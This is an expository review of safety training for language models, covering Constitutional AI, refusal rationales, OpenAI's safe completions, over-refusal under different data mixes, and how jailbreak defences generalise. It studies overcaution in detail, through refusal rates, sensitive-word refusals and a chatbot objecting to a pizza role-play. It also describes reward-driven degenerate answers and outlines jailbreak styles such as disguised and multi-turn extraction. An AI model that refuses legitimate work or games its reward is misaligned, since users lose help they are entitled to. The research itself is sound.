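A second Anthropic project changed both the candidate answers and the judge. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that after one objectionable request, the earlier assistant could answer evasively for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers' labels, which had rewarded evasion, and set out to train an assistant that always explains its objections.

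The process starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which often gives harmful answers to red-team prompts. The chatbot criticises its answer against a written principle and then rewrites it. The team repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts and used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. These answers were rarely evasive, so the model learned from examples that discussed sensitive subjects without helping anyone cause harm.

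In preference training, which comes next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt, and another language model picks the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. These AI comparisons, one for each prompt, are combined with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning follows as usual. Because both answers come from a model already trained to explain itself, the winner is more likely to be an objection that engages with the prompt, which the red-team conversations in the earlier project often lacked.

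The AI labels also record how confident the judge is. Let $q$ be the probability that it assigns to answer A, and let $d$ be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The usual loss on a pair then becomes

$$-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d)=q$. With $q=0.7$, the best gap is about 0.85, and widening it further raises the loss. With $q=1$, as in an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it became almost certain of nearly every choice, so the team limited $q$ to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without that limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme answers.

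Too much reinforcement learning still produced new kinds of stock answers. The assistant responded too harshly to harmful requests, or told most red-teamers that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, although the team judged this only by reading samples.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, they rated the assistant trained on AI comparisons as less harmful than the one trained on human red-team labels. However, the team had instructed them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the harmlessness ratings partly measured the non-evasive style the project was trying to produce. The harmlessness rating of the assistant trained on human labels fell late in training, which the team attributes to growing evasiveness.

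Constitutional AI also used a second measure, a language model trained to predict red-teamers' ratings of harm from 0 to 4. The model scored 256 answers to each of 64 prompts kept out of training. By this measure, the assistants trained on human labels and those trained on AI comparisons both became less harmful during training. The study therefore gives good evidence that people prefer an explained objection to an evasive one, but weaker evidence that the explained objection is safer.

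### Separating the refusal from its reason

A typical refusal combines a statement that the chatbot won't help with a rationale. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which of these parts makes models refuse harmless requests. They used supervised fine-tuning throughout, with no preference pairs, so their results bear only indirectly on preference training.

They kept the requests from existing safety examples and had a large language model rewrite the answers in three forms: the statement only, the rationale only, or the statement followed by the rationale. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and used the mix to fine-tune base models that had no earlier safety training. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with the safe prompts in XSTest.

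| Safety examples | Statement only | Rationale only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% | 35% |

All twelve versions complied with at most 3% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench, another test set, so safety on AdvBench had almost no room to improve. Extra examples of bare refusals made the model refuse many more harmless questions, while extra rationales had little effect on how often it refused them.

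Length does not explain the difference between rationales and bare statements, although rationales are longer. With 256 safety examples, a version that kept only the first sentence of each rationale reached 74% compliance on XSTest. Moving the statement from the beginning of the answer to the end mattered more, raising compliance from 39% to 60%.

Repeating the same opening seems to cause much of the drop in compliance, even when the opening has nothing to do with refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, compliance fell from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of mostly stock phrases raised compliance from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% for rationales alone. This fits the critics' view that safety training can teach a model to respond to surface features of a request with a standard opening.

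Another experiment tested whether a model could learn to associate the opening with a single word. The pair added refusal statements only to answers about requests containing a chosen word. When that word was "shoot", compliance with harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with those containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" barely changed. The result for "money" was less clear. Compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 36% when the statements accompanied that word, but it also fell to 42% when they accompanied any of the other four. There were only 50 questions per word, so the difference between 36% and 42% is three questions.

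Training on rationales alone sometimes left the models slightly less safe than training on both parts. On MaliciousInstruct, another set of direct harmful requests, Llama complied with 6% of requests after training on 256 rationales and 2% after training on both parts. With 512 examples, Mistral complied with 12% and 3%. But on four tests that include adversarial prompts, rationales alone did about as well as both parts, averaging 20% against 21% for Llama and 15% against 16% for Mistral.

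Specific rationales, which named the requested action instead of calling it "such a request", raised Llama's compliance on XSTest from 66% to 80%, but they also slightly raised its compliance with the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct, from 2% to 5%. Meta's own chat version of the same model complied with 85% of the safe XSTest prompts, so these small experiments are more useful for finding a cause of over-refusal than for showing how to build a finished chatbot.

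Developers can get some of the benefit while keeping the refusal statement. In *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept a standard refusal but put a rationale before it, again using supervised fine-tuning. They trained on 200 safety examples and 1,800 ordinary ones. With rationales written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B complied with 96% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 64% without rationales. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 1% or less. A model that writes the reason first can identify a question about killing a computer process as harmless before it starts to refuse.

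Some chat models can do this without new training. When Si and colleagues prompted the chat version of Llama 2 7B to reflect before answering, it complied with 94% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 84%, and with only 1% of the harmful ones, up from 0%. The model could evidently tell safe prompts from harmful ones better than it did in its ordinary answers.

Preference pairs might teach explanations without strengthening the stock opening, because DPO depends on the difference between two answers. Suppose both answers in a pair begin with the same words $u$, and continue with $v_w$ in the preferred answer and $v_l$ in the rejected one. The change in log-probability for the shared opening cancels:

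$$\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)=[\Delta(u)+\Delta(v_w)]-[\Delta(u)+\Delta(v_l)]=\Delta(v_w)-\Delta(v_l).$$

If a curt refusal and an explained one open with the same apology, preferring the explained one therefore trains the model to continue with a reason instead of stopping, but doesn't directly train it to apologize. Preferring a refusal to a harmful answer usually does train the apology directly, because the two answers begin differently. This suggests that red-team data should include comparisons between two safe answers, though neither of these fine-tuning studies tested that.

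### Rewarding what the answer contains

OpenAI has moved further from the bare refusal. In its earlier safety training, it taught models to comply or refuse based on the apparent intent of the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this approach can fail, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Because both requests sought the same details, o3 was wrong either to provide them or to refuse them.

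Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer instead. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer the reward

$$r=h\times s.$$

Here $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ is a score for how well the answer follows OpenAI's safety policy, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying needs in another way, for example with a well-reasoned refusal and a safe alternative. An answer that seriously violates the policy gets $s=0$, which cancels any reward for helpfulness.

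The reward scores one answer at a time, so this is not strictly training on preference pairs. But it makes explicit a choice that a single preference label leaves implicit, as the invented scores below for the address request show.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The street, without the house number | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
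| The full address | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The curt refusal gets a low reward even though it is perfectly safe, which encourages more helpful answers. But multiplying the scores can also favour a small leak. If giving the street had a safety score of 0.8 instead of 0.5, its reward would be 0.64, higher than that of the best refusal. SafeDPO's ideal solution rules this out, whereas safe completion lets enough helpfulness make up for a minor violation.

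OpenAI also changed its policy on requests about wrongdoing. The old policy was to refuse any request that sought advice on wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. The new one allows general information, such as a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but forbids answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. If the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

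### Results on dual-use requests

Safe-completion training should matter most for dual-use requests, which seem legitimate but could lead to harm if the answer is detailed enough. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a later model trained with safe completions, although those two differ in many other ways. A language model graded the models' answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT.

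In the controlled comparison, safe completion gave safer answers than refusal training to dual-use prompts and about equally safe answers to harmless and malicious ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, the helpfulness of safe answers rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point for malicious ones. Some of the increase comes from the scale, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, but its other improvements may have contributed.

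Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions. Three to five of them compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe completions safe, compared with 87% of the answers from the refusal-trained model. They found the safe completion more helpful 53% of the time and the other answer 30% of the time. Safe completion also reduced the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third.

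The team also tested 620 prompts related to biological risk. In the controlled comparison, safe completion was as safe as refusal training and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These results date from August 2025.

### Whether fuller answers leak more

A longer answer to a harmful request has more room for a dangerous detail. Even a general overview might give an attacker the right terms to search for or suggest the next question, which a curt refusal would not. Yuan and colleagues found a small sign of this risk. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model in the controlled comparison was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse. They argue that the extra failures were probably minor, since the safe-completion model's unsafe answers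 were less severe in general.

That defence is reasonable, because the severity of a model's failures matters as well as their frequency. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to 4% of requests with an average harm of 1, and another to 3% with an average harm of 3. The first fails more often but does less than half the expected harm. The calculation works only if the graders can recognise dangerous detail. In OpenAI's study, the main grader was a language model. The human reviewers had a good record on knowledge work but would not necessarily know which detail a would-be poisoner lacks.

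A more serious gap is that the team graded each answer separately. An attacker can ask for a general overview, then a clarification, then help with a problem, and combine several acceptable answers into one that no policy would allow. According to the paper, attackers often move from general discussion to operational detail this way. A model that stops at the first suspicious question is harder to exploit, but it also turns away students and researchers who ask the same question.

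A developer can improve refusals without answering more requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives, but its own method doesn't change which requests the model refuses. It steers the model's internal signals as the model writes, to make refusals more constructive. In the address request, for example, the model can explain its refusal and suggest writing to the person through an employer without revealing anything about where they live, whereas naming the street would reveal part of the address.

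To settle the question, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same red-team prompts, with the same rejected answers and the same preference method. Only the preferred answers would differ:

- a curt refusal;
- a refusal with a specific reason;
- a refusal with a reason and a safe alternative;
- a partial answer without operational detail.

Expert red-teamers who did not know which model they faced would then have a fixed number of turns to extract something useful. Other experts would compare everything the red-teamers gathered in a conversation with what an ordinary web search provides. The models would also answer borderline prompts, to measure over-refusal. If the second and third models refused fewer harmless requests and revealed no more than the first, the objection would not hold for explained refusals. If only the fourth revealed more, the danger would come from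 partial answers, and developers could train models to explain their refusals without accepting that risk.

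## How much helpfulness is lost

Training on red-team prompts can make a model refuse more harmless questions, which is a failure even when the model explains the refusal well. Researchers explain this effect in two ways. Over-refusal may be an unavoidable result of safety data, so that any model trained to resist harmful requests will also refuse more legitimate ones. Or it may result from how developers mix the data, in which case adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks could prevent much of it.

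### A stricter model or a more discerning one

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, makes the difference precise. Suppose a chatbot gives every prompt a harm score and refuses if the score is above a threshold $t$. The scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful prompts follow a bell curve centred on $d$, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then

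$$\text{attack success rate}=\Phi(t-d),\qquad \text{over-refusal rate}=1-\Phi(t),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The number $d$ measures how well the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

With $d=2$ and $t=1$, the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate are both about 16%. Lowering the threshold $t$ to 0 cuts attack success to about 2% but raises over-refusal to 50%. Raising $d$ to 3 and keeping $t$ at 1 also cuts attack success to about 2%, but over-refusal stays at about 16%.

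Rearranging the formulas gives

$$d=\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{attack success rate})+\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{over-refusal rate}),$$

so anyone can estimate $d$ from a pair of published error rates. This is more useful here than adding up the two rates, because their sum can rise when a model only becomes stricter. In the example it rises from 32% to 52%, although $d$ is still 2. Real chatbots have no such tidy scores, and testers often measure the two rates on unrelated sets of prompts. The values of $d$ below don't appear in the papers and are only rough guides.

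### Lost ability is a separate problem

A chatbot can also become less helpful by getting worse at answering. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports this for Qwen 2.5 7B, a chat model that was already safe, after supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of safety examples and ordinary instructions. Very little of the damage was over-refusal, as the model's refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest rose only from 0.8% to 2.0%. Its accuracy on five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 75.8% to 55.7%. It even became less safe, with its share of safe answers to unsafe prompts from real users falling from 95.5% to 59.4%.

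Falcon's drop in mathematics after preference optimisation was also a loss of ability, though the model could hardly do mathematics beforehand. Refusals can look like lost ability in testing, because a model scores nothing on an exam question it declines. Developers therefore need separate tests for refusals and ability, and an average helpfulness score is a poor substitute for either.

### Llama 2 with growing amounts of safety data

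In an early experiment in 2023, Meta varied the amount of safety data while developing the chat version of Llama 2. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and trained six versions of the model with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Two reward models then scored each version's answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

With more safety data, the average safety score rose substantially and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta suggested that the model already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline. But people who talked to the versions with more safety data found them more conservative, so the team trained a classifier to detect refusals and measured how often each version declined harmless requests.

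On ordinary prompts, over-refusal rose from 0.006% to about 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 borderline prompts that Meta designed to look adversarial, it rose from 15% to 27%, or by about 25 prompts. Sensitive words often caused these refusals. For example, one version treated a request for the recipe of a sweet with "crack" in its name as a question about drugs.

These refusals could occur with little change in average helpfulness. Eight refusals among roughly 16,000 ordinary prompts would lower the mean score by only 0.0004, even if each refusal lowered the score for its prompt by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An individual user can still get a much less helpful response. In one published example, a user asks the chatbot to play someone with strong opinions about pizza and invites it out for a slice. The version trained with half the safety data plays along and gets a helpfulness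 score of 0.81. The version trained with all the safety data scores 0.04 because it objects to the user calling pineapple on pizza an "abomination".

Some refusals replaced answers that were already bad. When a user asked about the taste of a dessert with a suggestive name, the version without safety data described a spicy Thai dish of fish or meat and got a helpfulness score of 0.18. The version with all the safety data mistook the question for a sexual one, refused, and scored 0.07, so the user lost very little from the refusal.

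How much helpfulness is lost overall depends on what people ask. If 1% of harmless requests are borderline, then at the higher rates the chatbot refuses about 0.32% of harmless requests, and about 85% of those refusals are for borderline prompts. A company whose customers ask about medicines or computer security would probably see more of these refusals.

It is less clear that preference training caused the increase. Meta said the experiment varied the safety data in its RLHF stage, but it followed the procedure for supervised fine-tuning, starting from the pretrained model and making two passes through the data. The six versions therefore seem to have been trained on single answers, not preference pairs. Meta made one comparison within RLHF, between a version trained with adversarial prompts and one trained without them. Safety scores improved and the distribution of helpfulness scores did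 not worsen, but Meta gave no over-refusal rates for that pair.

Another part of the project suggests that the choice of prompts for safety training matters. Meta had the model answer prompts under an instruction to be safe, then trained it, also by supervised fine-tuning, to give the same answers without the instruction. Doing this on ordinary helpful prompts led to more false refusals. Meta therefore used the technique only on adversarial prompts, and kept a new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

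### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

WildJailbreak has about 262,000 prompts in four groups: direct harmful, direct harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless. Researchers can vary the mix of these groups to test its effect. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes an experiment that trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, from which the team had removed refusals. The full version added 50,000 examples from each WildJailbreak group, while other versions used only some of the groups. All the training was supervised fine-tuning, so it included no rejected answers.

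Each reduced version kept either two groups or one, as the table shows, rather than removing one group at a time. The direct harmful requests come from HarmBench, a public test, and the disguised prompts come from WildJailbreak's test set. The last column gives the estimate of $d$ for the disguised prompts.

| WildJailbreak groups used in training | Attack success rate, direct | Attack success rate, disguised | Refuses disguised harmless prompts | Estimated $d$ |
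|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 1.9 |
| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 4.3 |
| Direct and disguised harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 2.8 |
| Direct harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 2.1 |
| Direct harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 2.0% | 1.8 |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.9 |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 2.2 |

Training on harmful prompts alone produced the lowest attack success rate on disguised prompts, but the model then refused 136 of the 250 harmless test prompts written in the same style. Adding harmless examples to the training data cut those refusals to four (1.6%) and raised the attack success rate by only 1.5 percentage points. The test set is small, but the drop in refusals is far too large to be chance. These results are strong evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and helpfulness, at least in supervised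 fine-tuning.

This problem would not have shown up on XSTest. Its safe prompts are short and direct, and the version trained only on harmful data refused 10.0% of them, compared with 8.8% for the version trained on all four groups, a difference of three prompts. It would not have shown up on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, either. The harmful-only version scored 6.06, while the version without WildJailbreak scored 5.84. Unlike the fine-tuned Qwen, the harmful-only version kept its general abilities but refused prompts that looked like attacks.

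Training on direct or disguised prompts also made the model safer on the other kind, but training on disguised prompts helped more. Training on both disguised groups cut the attack success rate on direct requests from 59.1% to 20.8%, while training on both direct groups cut the rate on disguised requests from 71.0% to 57.5%. One likely reason is that a disguised prompt still contains the harmful request, so a model that learns to refuse it also learns something about the plain version, whereas plain requests give it no practice at recognizing disguised ones. Combining direct and disguised prompts worked best overall, although training on only the direct groups was slightly safer on direct requests.

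Harmless examples sometimes made the model safer. Attack success fell from 32.1% to 20.8% on direct requests, and from 44.3% to 16.0% on a separate set of human-written jailbreaks, when the training data included disguised harmless prompts as well as disguised harmful ones. Perhaps the model could no longer identify harmful prompts by their style and had to learn more about their content. Adding the harmless prompts may also have increased the total amount of training data, which could explain part of the gain.

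Answer quality also mattered. One baseline used supervised fine-tuning on existing safety data, including the preferred answers from red-team comparisons. Its attack success rate on direct requests was 66.0%, higher than with no added safety data. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that an answer can win a comparison without being good enough to imitate, and the McGill and Mila audit found many preferred answers like this.

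A developer could apply the same idea to preference training by pairing each harmless prompt with a helpful answer as the preferred response and a needless refusal as the rejected one. DPO would then train the model directly against the refusal. This might reduce over-refusal further, but an experiment without rejected answers can't test this.

### Borderline prompts in Llama 3's preference data

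Meta used a version of this remedy for its next generation of models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it combined adversarial and borderline examples in the DPO data, wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals, and adjusted the mix of data to the size of the model. In the supervised stage, the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one.

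The threshold model suggests why size could matter. Suppose the small model has $d=3$, the large one has $d=4$, and the developer wants an attack success rate of about 2% from both. The thresholds must then be 1 and 2, which give over-refusal rates of 16% and 2%. Being equally strict with both models would make the small one unsafe or the large one needlessly cautious. But Meta changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the finished models how much the borderline examples contributed.

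Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier that Meta released with these models, provides separate evidence that safety measures can reduce helpfulness by different amounts. A developer can use it to screen the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer or both. The table shows how each option changed the error rates of the largest Llama 3 model in English, compared with using no filter.

| What the filter checks | Change in unsafe answers | Change in over-refusal |
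|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −76% | +95% |
| Answer | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

The answer filter removed almost as many unsafe answers as the prompt filter and caused about a quarter as many additional refusals. For example, a chatbot that refused 4% of harmless prompts without a filter would refuse about 8% with the prompt filter and about 5% with the answer filter. The answer filter also caused fewer additional refusals than the prompt filter in the seven other languages tested.

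An alarming prompt can have a harmless answer, so a filter that reads the answer has better evidence than one that reads only the prompt. Safe-completion training relies on the same advantage. Llama Guard is separate from preference training, so these figures don't measure the effect of Llama 3's DPO data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* treats some increase in refusals as a general drawback of safety measures. Even the best filter arrangement raised over-refusal, which is consistent with that view.

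### Choosing between two safe answers

Kumarage and colleagues found severe over-refusal when they built preference pairs in the standard way. Their method, AIDSAFE, first uses several language-model agents to write reasoning about safety policies. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on this reasoning. For the DPO stage that followed, they sampled several answers from the fine-tuned model to each of 3,000 new BeaverTails prompts and ranked them with a safety classifier. They used the highest-ranked answer as the preferred one and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one.

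By then the model was already fairly safe, so the rejected answers usually followed the safety policies about as well as the preferred ones. DPO on these pairs raised safety to 100%, but accuracy on XSTest, the over-refusal test, fell from 91.84% to as low as 51.82%, which means the model refused almost half of the test's harmless prompts. Kumarage and colleagues mention these figures in passing, without full results, so the over-refusal figure may be the worst of several runs.

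The DPO loss helps explain how small differences could have such a large effect. Suppose the classifier gives one answer a 2% chance of being unsafe and the other a 4% chance. Because the pair records only which answer won, DPO gives it the same initial weight as a refusal paired with dangerous instructions. It then keeps strengthening the model's preference for the winner, even though the classifier rated the two answers almost equally safe. If the winning answers tend to be slightly more cautious, the model learns to be more cautious everywhere. Kumarage and colleagues describe the result as overfitting.

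Graded labels like those in Constitutional AI could limit this. A developer could also discard pairs whose scores are too close.

The team instead made the rejected answers worse. They used another language model, which they call an "ear-whisperer", to lead the chatbot towards flawed reasoning when it wrote those answers. The preferred answers still came from normal sampling. The table shows $d$ over the course of training, where $d$ combines the chatbot's error rates on unsafe prompts from real users and on harmless XSTest prompts.

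| Stage of training | Unsafe answers to users' unsafe prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | MMLU accuracy | Estimated $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.0% | 1.2% | 35.4% | 1.8 |
| After supervised reasoning | 14.1% | 8.2% | 34.5% | 2.5 |
| After DPO with worse rejected answers | 5.8% | 19.3% | 33.1% | 2.4 |

Supervised training on written reasoning made the model better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. DPO then made it stricter without improving the separation. On the study's two other safety tests, the estimated $d$ fell after DPO, from 3.1 to 2.8 and from 3.0 to 2.5. General ability hardly changed, but the model scored 35% on an exam where guessing scores 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

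Choosing better rejected answers cut over-refusal from about 48% to 19%, but did not bring it back to 8%. The prompts may explain some of the remaining over-refusal, because the red-team questions from BeaverTails were not deliberately mixed with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding such prompts might have raised $d$, as it did for WildJailbreak, but the AIDSAFE experiments did not test this.

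### DPO on harmful prompts alone

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) reused WildJailbreak in preference training and found much less over-refusal than one might expect from AIDSAFE. It built DPO baselines from 1,600 of the dataset's direct harmful prompts and no harmless ones, starting with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. For each prompt, Meta's safety-trained chat model supplied the preferred answer and this uncensored model the rejected one.

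The team trained one version for 100 steps and another for 800. They evaluated both on six general safety tests, seven sets of HarmBench attacks, and 200 harmless prompts. The uncensored model gave unsafe answers to between 41% and 91% of prompts on the general tests and between 66% and 93% on the HarmBench attacks.

| Version | Attack success rate, general tests | Attack success rate, HarmBench attacks | Refuses harmless prompts |
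|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 100 steps | 34.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| DPO, 800 steps | 18.4% | 43.0% | 6.5% |
| QA-LIGN, 100 steps | 18.7% | 51.8% | 0.7% |

Results differ widely across the general tests, but the averages mostly reflect ALERT, the test that Alami and colleagues used on Falcon, because most of the prompts come from it. The 800-step version gave unsafe answers to 16% of ALERT prompts but 56% of AdvBench prompts.

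Dineen and colleagues present the baselines' refusals of harmless prompts as a weakness of DPO, but the uncensored model already refused about 5.0% of the same prompts before DPO. After 800 steps, it refused only about three more prompts out of 200. Meta's chat model, which generated the preferred refusals, refused about 15%, so Meta's borderline data had not eliminated over-refusal. DPO trained the uncensored model to refuse many harmful requests without making it refuse harmless ones as often as Meta's model did.

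WildJailbreak's supervised experiment shows a similar pattern. Training on direct harmful prompts alone caused few refusals of disguised harmless prompts, while training on disguised harmful prompts alone caused many. The subject of a direct request often reveals its aim, so a model can learn to refuse it without learning to refuse a whole style of writing. Dineen and colleagues did not test DPO on disguised harmful prompts alone, where the danger of over-refusal is probably greater. Their 800-step version still gave many unsafe answers, and further training might have made it refuse more prompts of every kind.

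QA-LIGN itself trained only on harmful prompts too. Its reward comes from 167 questions about an answer, which a language model grades and the program combines into scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each between −1 and 1. The basic reward for an answer is

$$r=\min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\ \frac{s_{\text{helpful}}+s_{\text{honest}}+s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right).$$

Suppose a curt refusal scores 1 for honesty, 1 for harmlessness and −0.5 for helpfulness, for an average reward of 0.5. A refusal that also offers a safe alternative might score 0.5 for helpfulness, which raises the reward to 0.83. A harmful answer with a harmlessness score of −1 gets a reward of −1 however helpful it is. The reward therefore favors safe, useful responses even when every training prompt is harmful.

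After this training, the chatbot refused 0.7% of the harmless prompts, fewer than the uncensored model did. The method also has the chatbot draft, criticise and revise its answers, so the reward may not be the only reason for the low refusal rate. Still, the result is strong evidence that harmful prompts don't inevitably cause over-refusal.

General ability also held up. QA-LIGN was about 4% more accurate than the uncensored model on a set of math problems, and the 800-step DPO version did almost as well. The preferred answers came from Meta's own chat model, which may have restored some ability that the uncensored model had lost.

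### Comparing mixtures at equal safety

The evidence suggests that over-refusal depends mainly on how developers build and mix the data, but the best support comes from WildJailbreak's supervised experiment. The preference-training studies changed the answers or the reward without varying the share of harmless prompts. Error rates in the system cards that companies publish with new models can't settle this, because a finished chatbot has usually gone through several kinds of training and an outsider can't trace its refusals to particular preference pairs.

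A better test would adapt the WildJailbreak experiment to DPO. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same 10,000 harmful pairs, half direct and half disguised, with a refusal preferred in each. Every copy would also receive 10,000 additional pairs, so that the total amount of data stayed the same:

- more harmful prompts, with a refusal preferred;
- ordinary questions, with the better of two helpful answers preferred;
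- direct borderline prompts, with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal;
- disguised borderline prompts, with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal.

The researchers would save each copy of the model at many points during training and compare over-refusal at equal attack success rates. Otherwise, a mixture could seem better only because it produced a less strict model. If safety data inevitably causes over-refusal, all four copies should refuse about the same number of harmless prompts once they are equally safe. If the mixture is responsible, the copies trained on borderline prompts should refuse fewer. A separate test with no sensitive questions would measure general ability.

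The harmless test prompts should come from real users whose requests played no part in building the training data. In the WildJailbreak experiment, the same automated tool disguised both the training prompts and the test prompts, so the model may partly have learned to recognise that tool's harmless lookalikes.

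## Whether protection extends to attacks absent from the data

Developers can train a chatbot only on known attacks, and people keep inventing new ones. The value of preference pairs after release therefore depends on how well refusals learned from known attacks carry over to new ones. Published results range from a nearly complete defence to no effect. Much of that spread arises because researchers use "unseen" for tests of very different difficulty.

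### What a test can hold back

If the training pairs include requests for home addresses disguised as role-play, a tester can change the request, the topic or the disguise, or let an attacker adapt to the trained model.

| Test | Example | What success rules out | What success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New requests under a known attack type | Another person's address, again in a role-play | The model memorised individual prompts | It may refuse anything that resembles the role-play |
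| New topics | Help with tax fraud, in the same role-play | It reacts only to words about addresses | It may still be reacting to the role-play |
| New attack types | The address again, in a language absent from the pairs | It reacts only to the disguises it has seen | It may refuse anything long or odd |
| Attackers who adapt | Someone who keeps changing the request until the model complies | It stops only ready-made attacks | A more skilled or patient attacker may succeed |

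This order is only a rough guide to difficulty, because even one attack type can vary widely. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) examined PAIR, an automated attack that takes many forms. A model trained with DPO without prior fine-tuning refused the more varied forms less consistently than one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made DPO's learning more focused.

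A test can also change the topic and the disguise together. This makes a harder test than changing either alone, but if the model fails, it is unclear which change was responsible.

### Egida's unfamiliar topics and attack styles

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues designed Egida, a collection of harmful requests rewritten in 20 attack styles, to test models on both topics and styles absent from training. Training used six broad topics and 11 styles. The test used three other topics (illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health) and the remaining nine styles. For the test, the team chose the styles that had drawn the most unsafe answers from the original models, which makes it harder than a random split would be. They reused safe replies to the plain requests as the preferred answers to the disguised versions.

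According to the paper, DPO cut the attack success rate by 10% to 30%, and the results for the four released models show that these are percentage points. The group publishes its models under the name HPAI-BSC and lists each model's results on a separate page. The table also gives the share of hard borderline prompts from OR-Bench that each model refused and a rough estimate of $d$, which measures how well a model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

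| Model | Attack success rate | Cut in points | Relative cut | Refuses hard borderline prompts | Estimated $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% → 3.8% | 30.9 | 89% | 32.4% → 31.9% | 0.9 → 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.4% → 0.9% | 26.5 | 97% | 2.2% → 35.1% | 2.6 → 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.1% → 32.2% | 14.9 | 32% | 17.5% → 24.0% | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.5% → 12.5% | 11.0 | 47% | 10.2% → 17.0% | 2.0 → 2.1 |

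In relative terms, the reduction ranges from about a third to nearly 100%. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues attribute it to 2,000 training examples in their abstract, but to the full training sets, which had up to 6,410 pairs, in the body of the paper. Three of the four models had made most of their gains by 2,000 pairs, while Qwen 7B kept improving steadily as the data grew.

The team also reports that the most successful unfamiliar style ended with a success rate of around 5%. This figure can apply only to the Llama models. The rates in the table are averages over attack styles, so where the average is 12.5% or 32.2%, at least one style must succeed at least that often.

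### Safer models and stricter models

Model family made more difference than size. After training on only 1,000 pairs, the small Llama model was safer than the large Qwen model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no explanation in the developers' technical reports, since both families were pretrained on similar amounts of text and had already gone through DPO.

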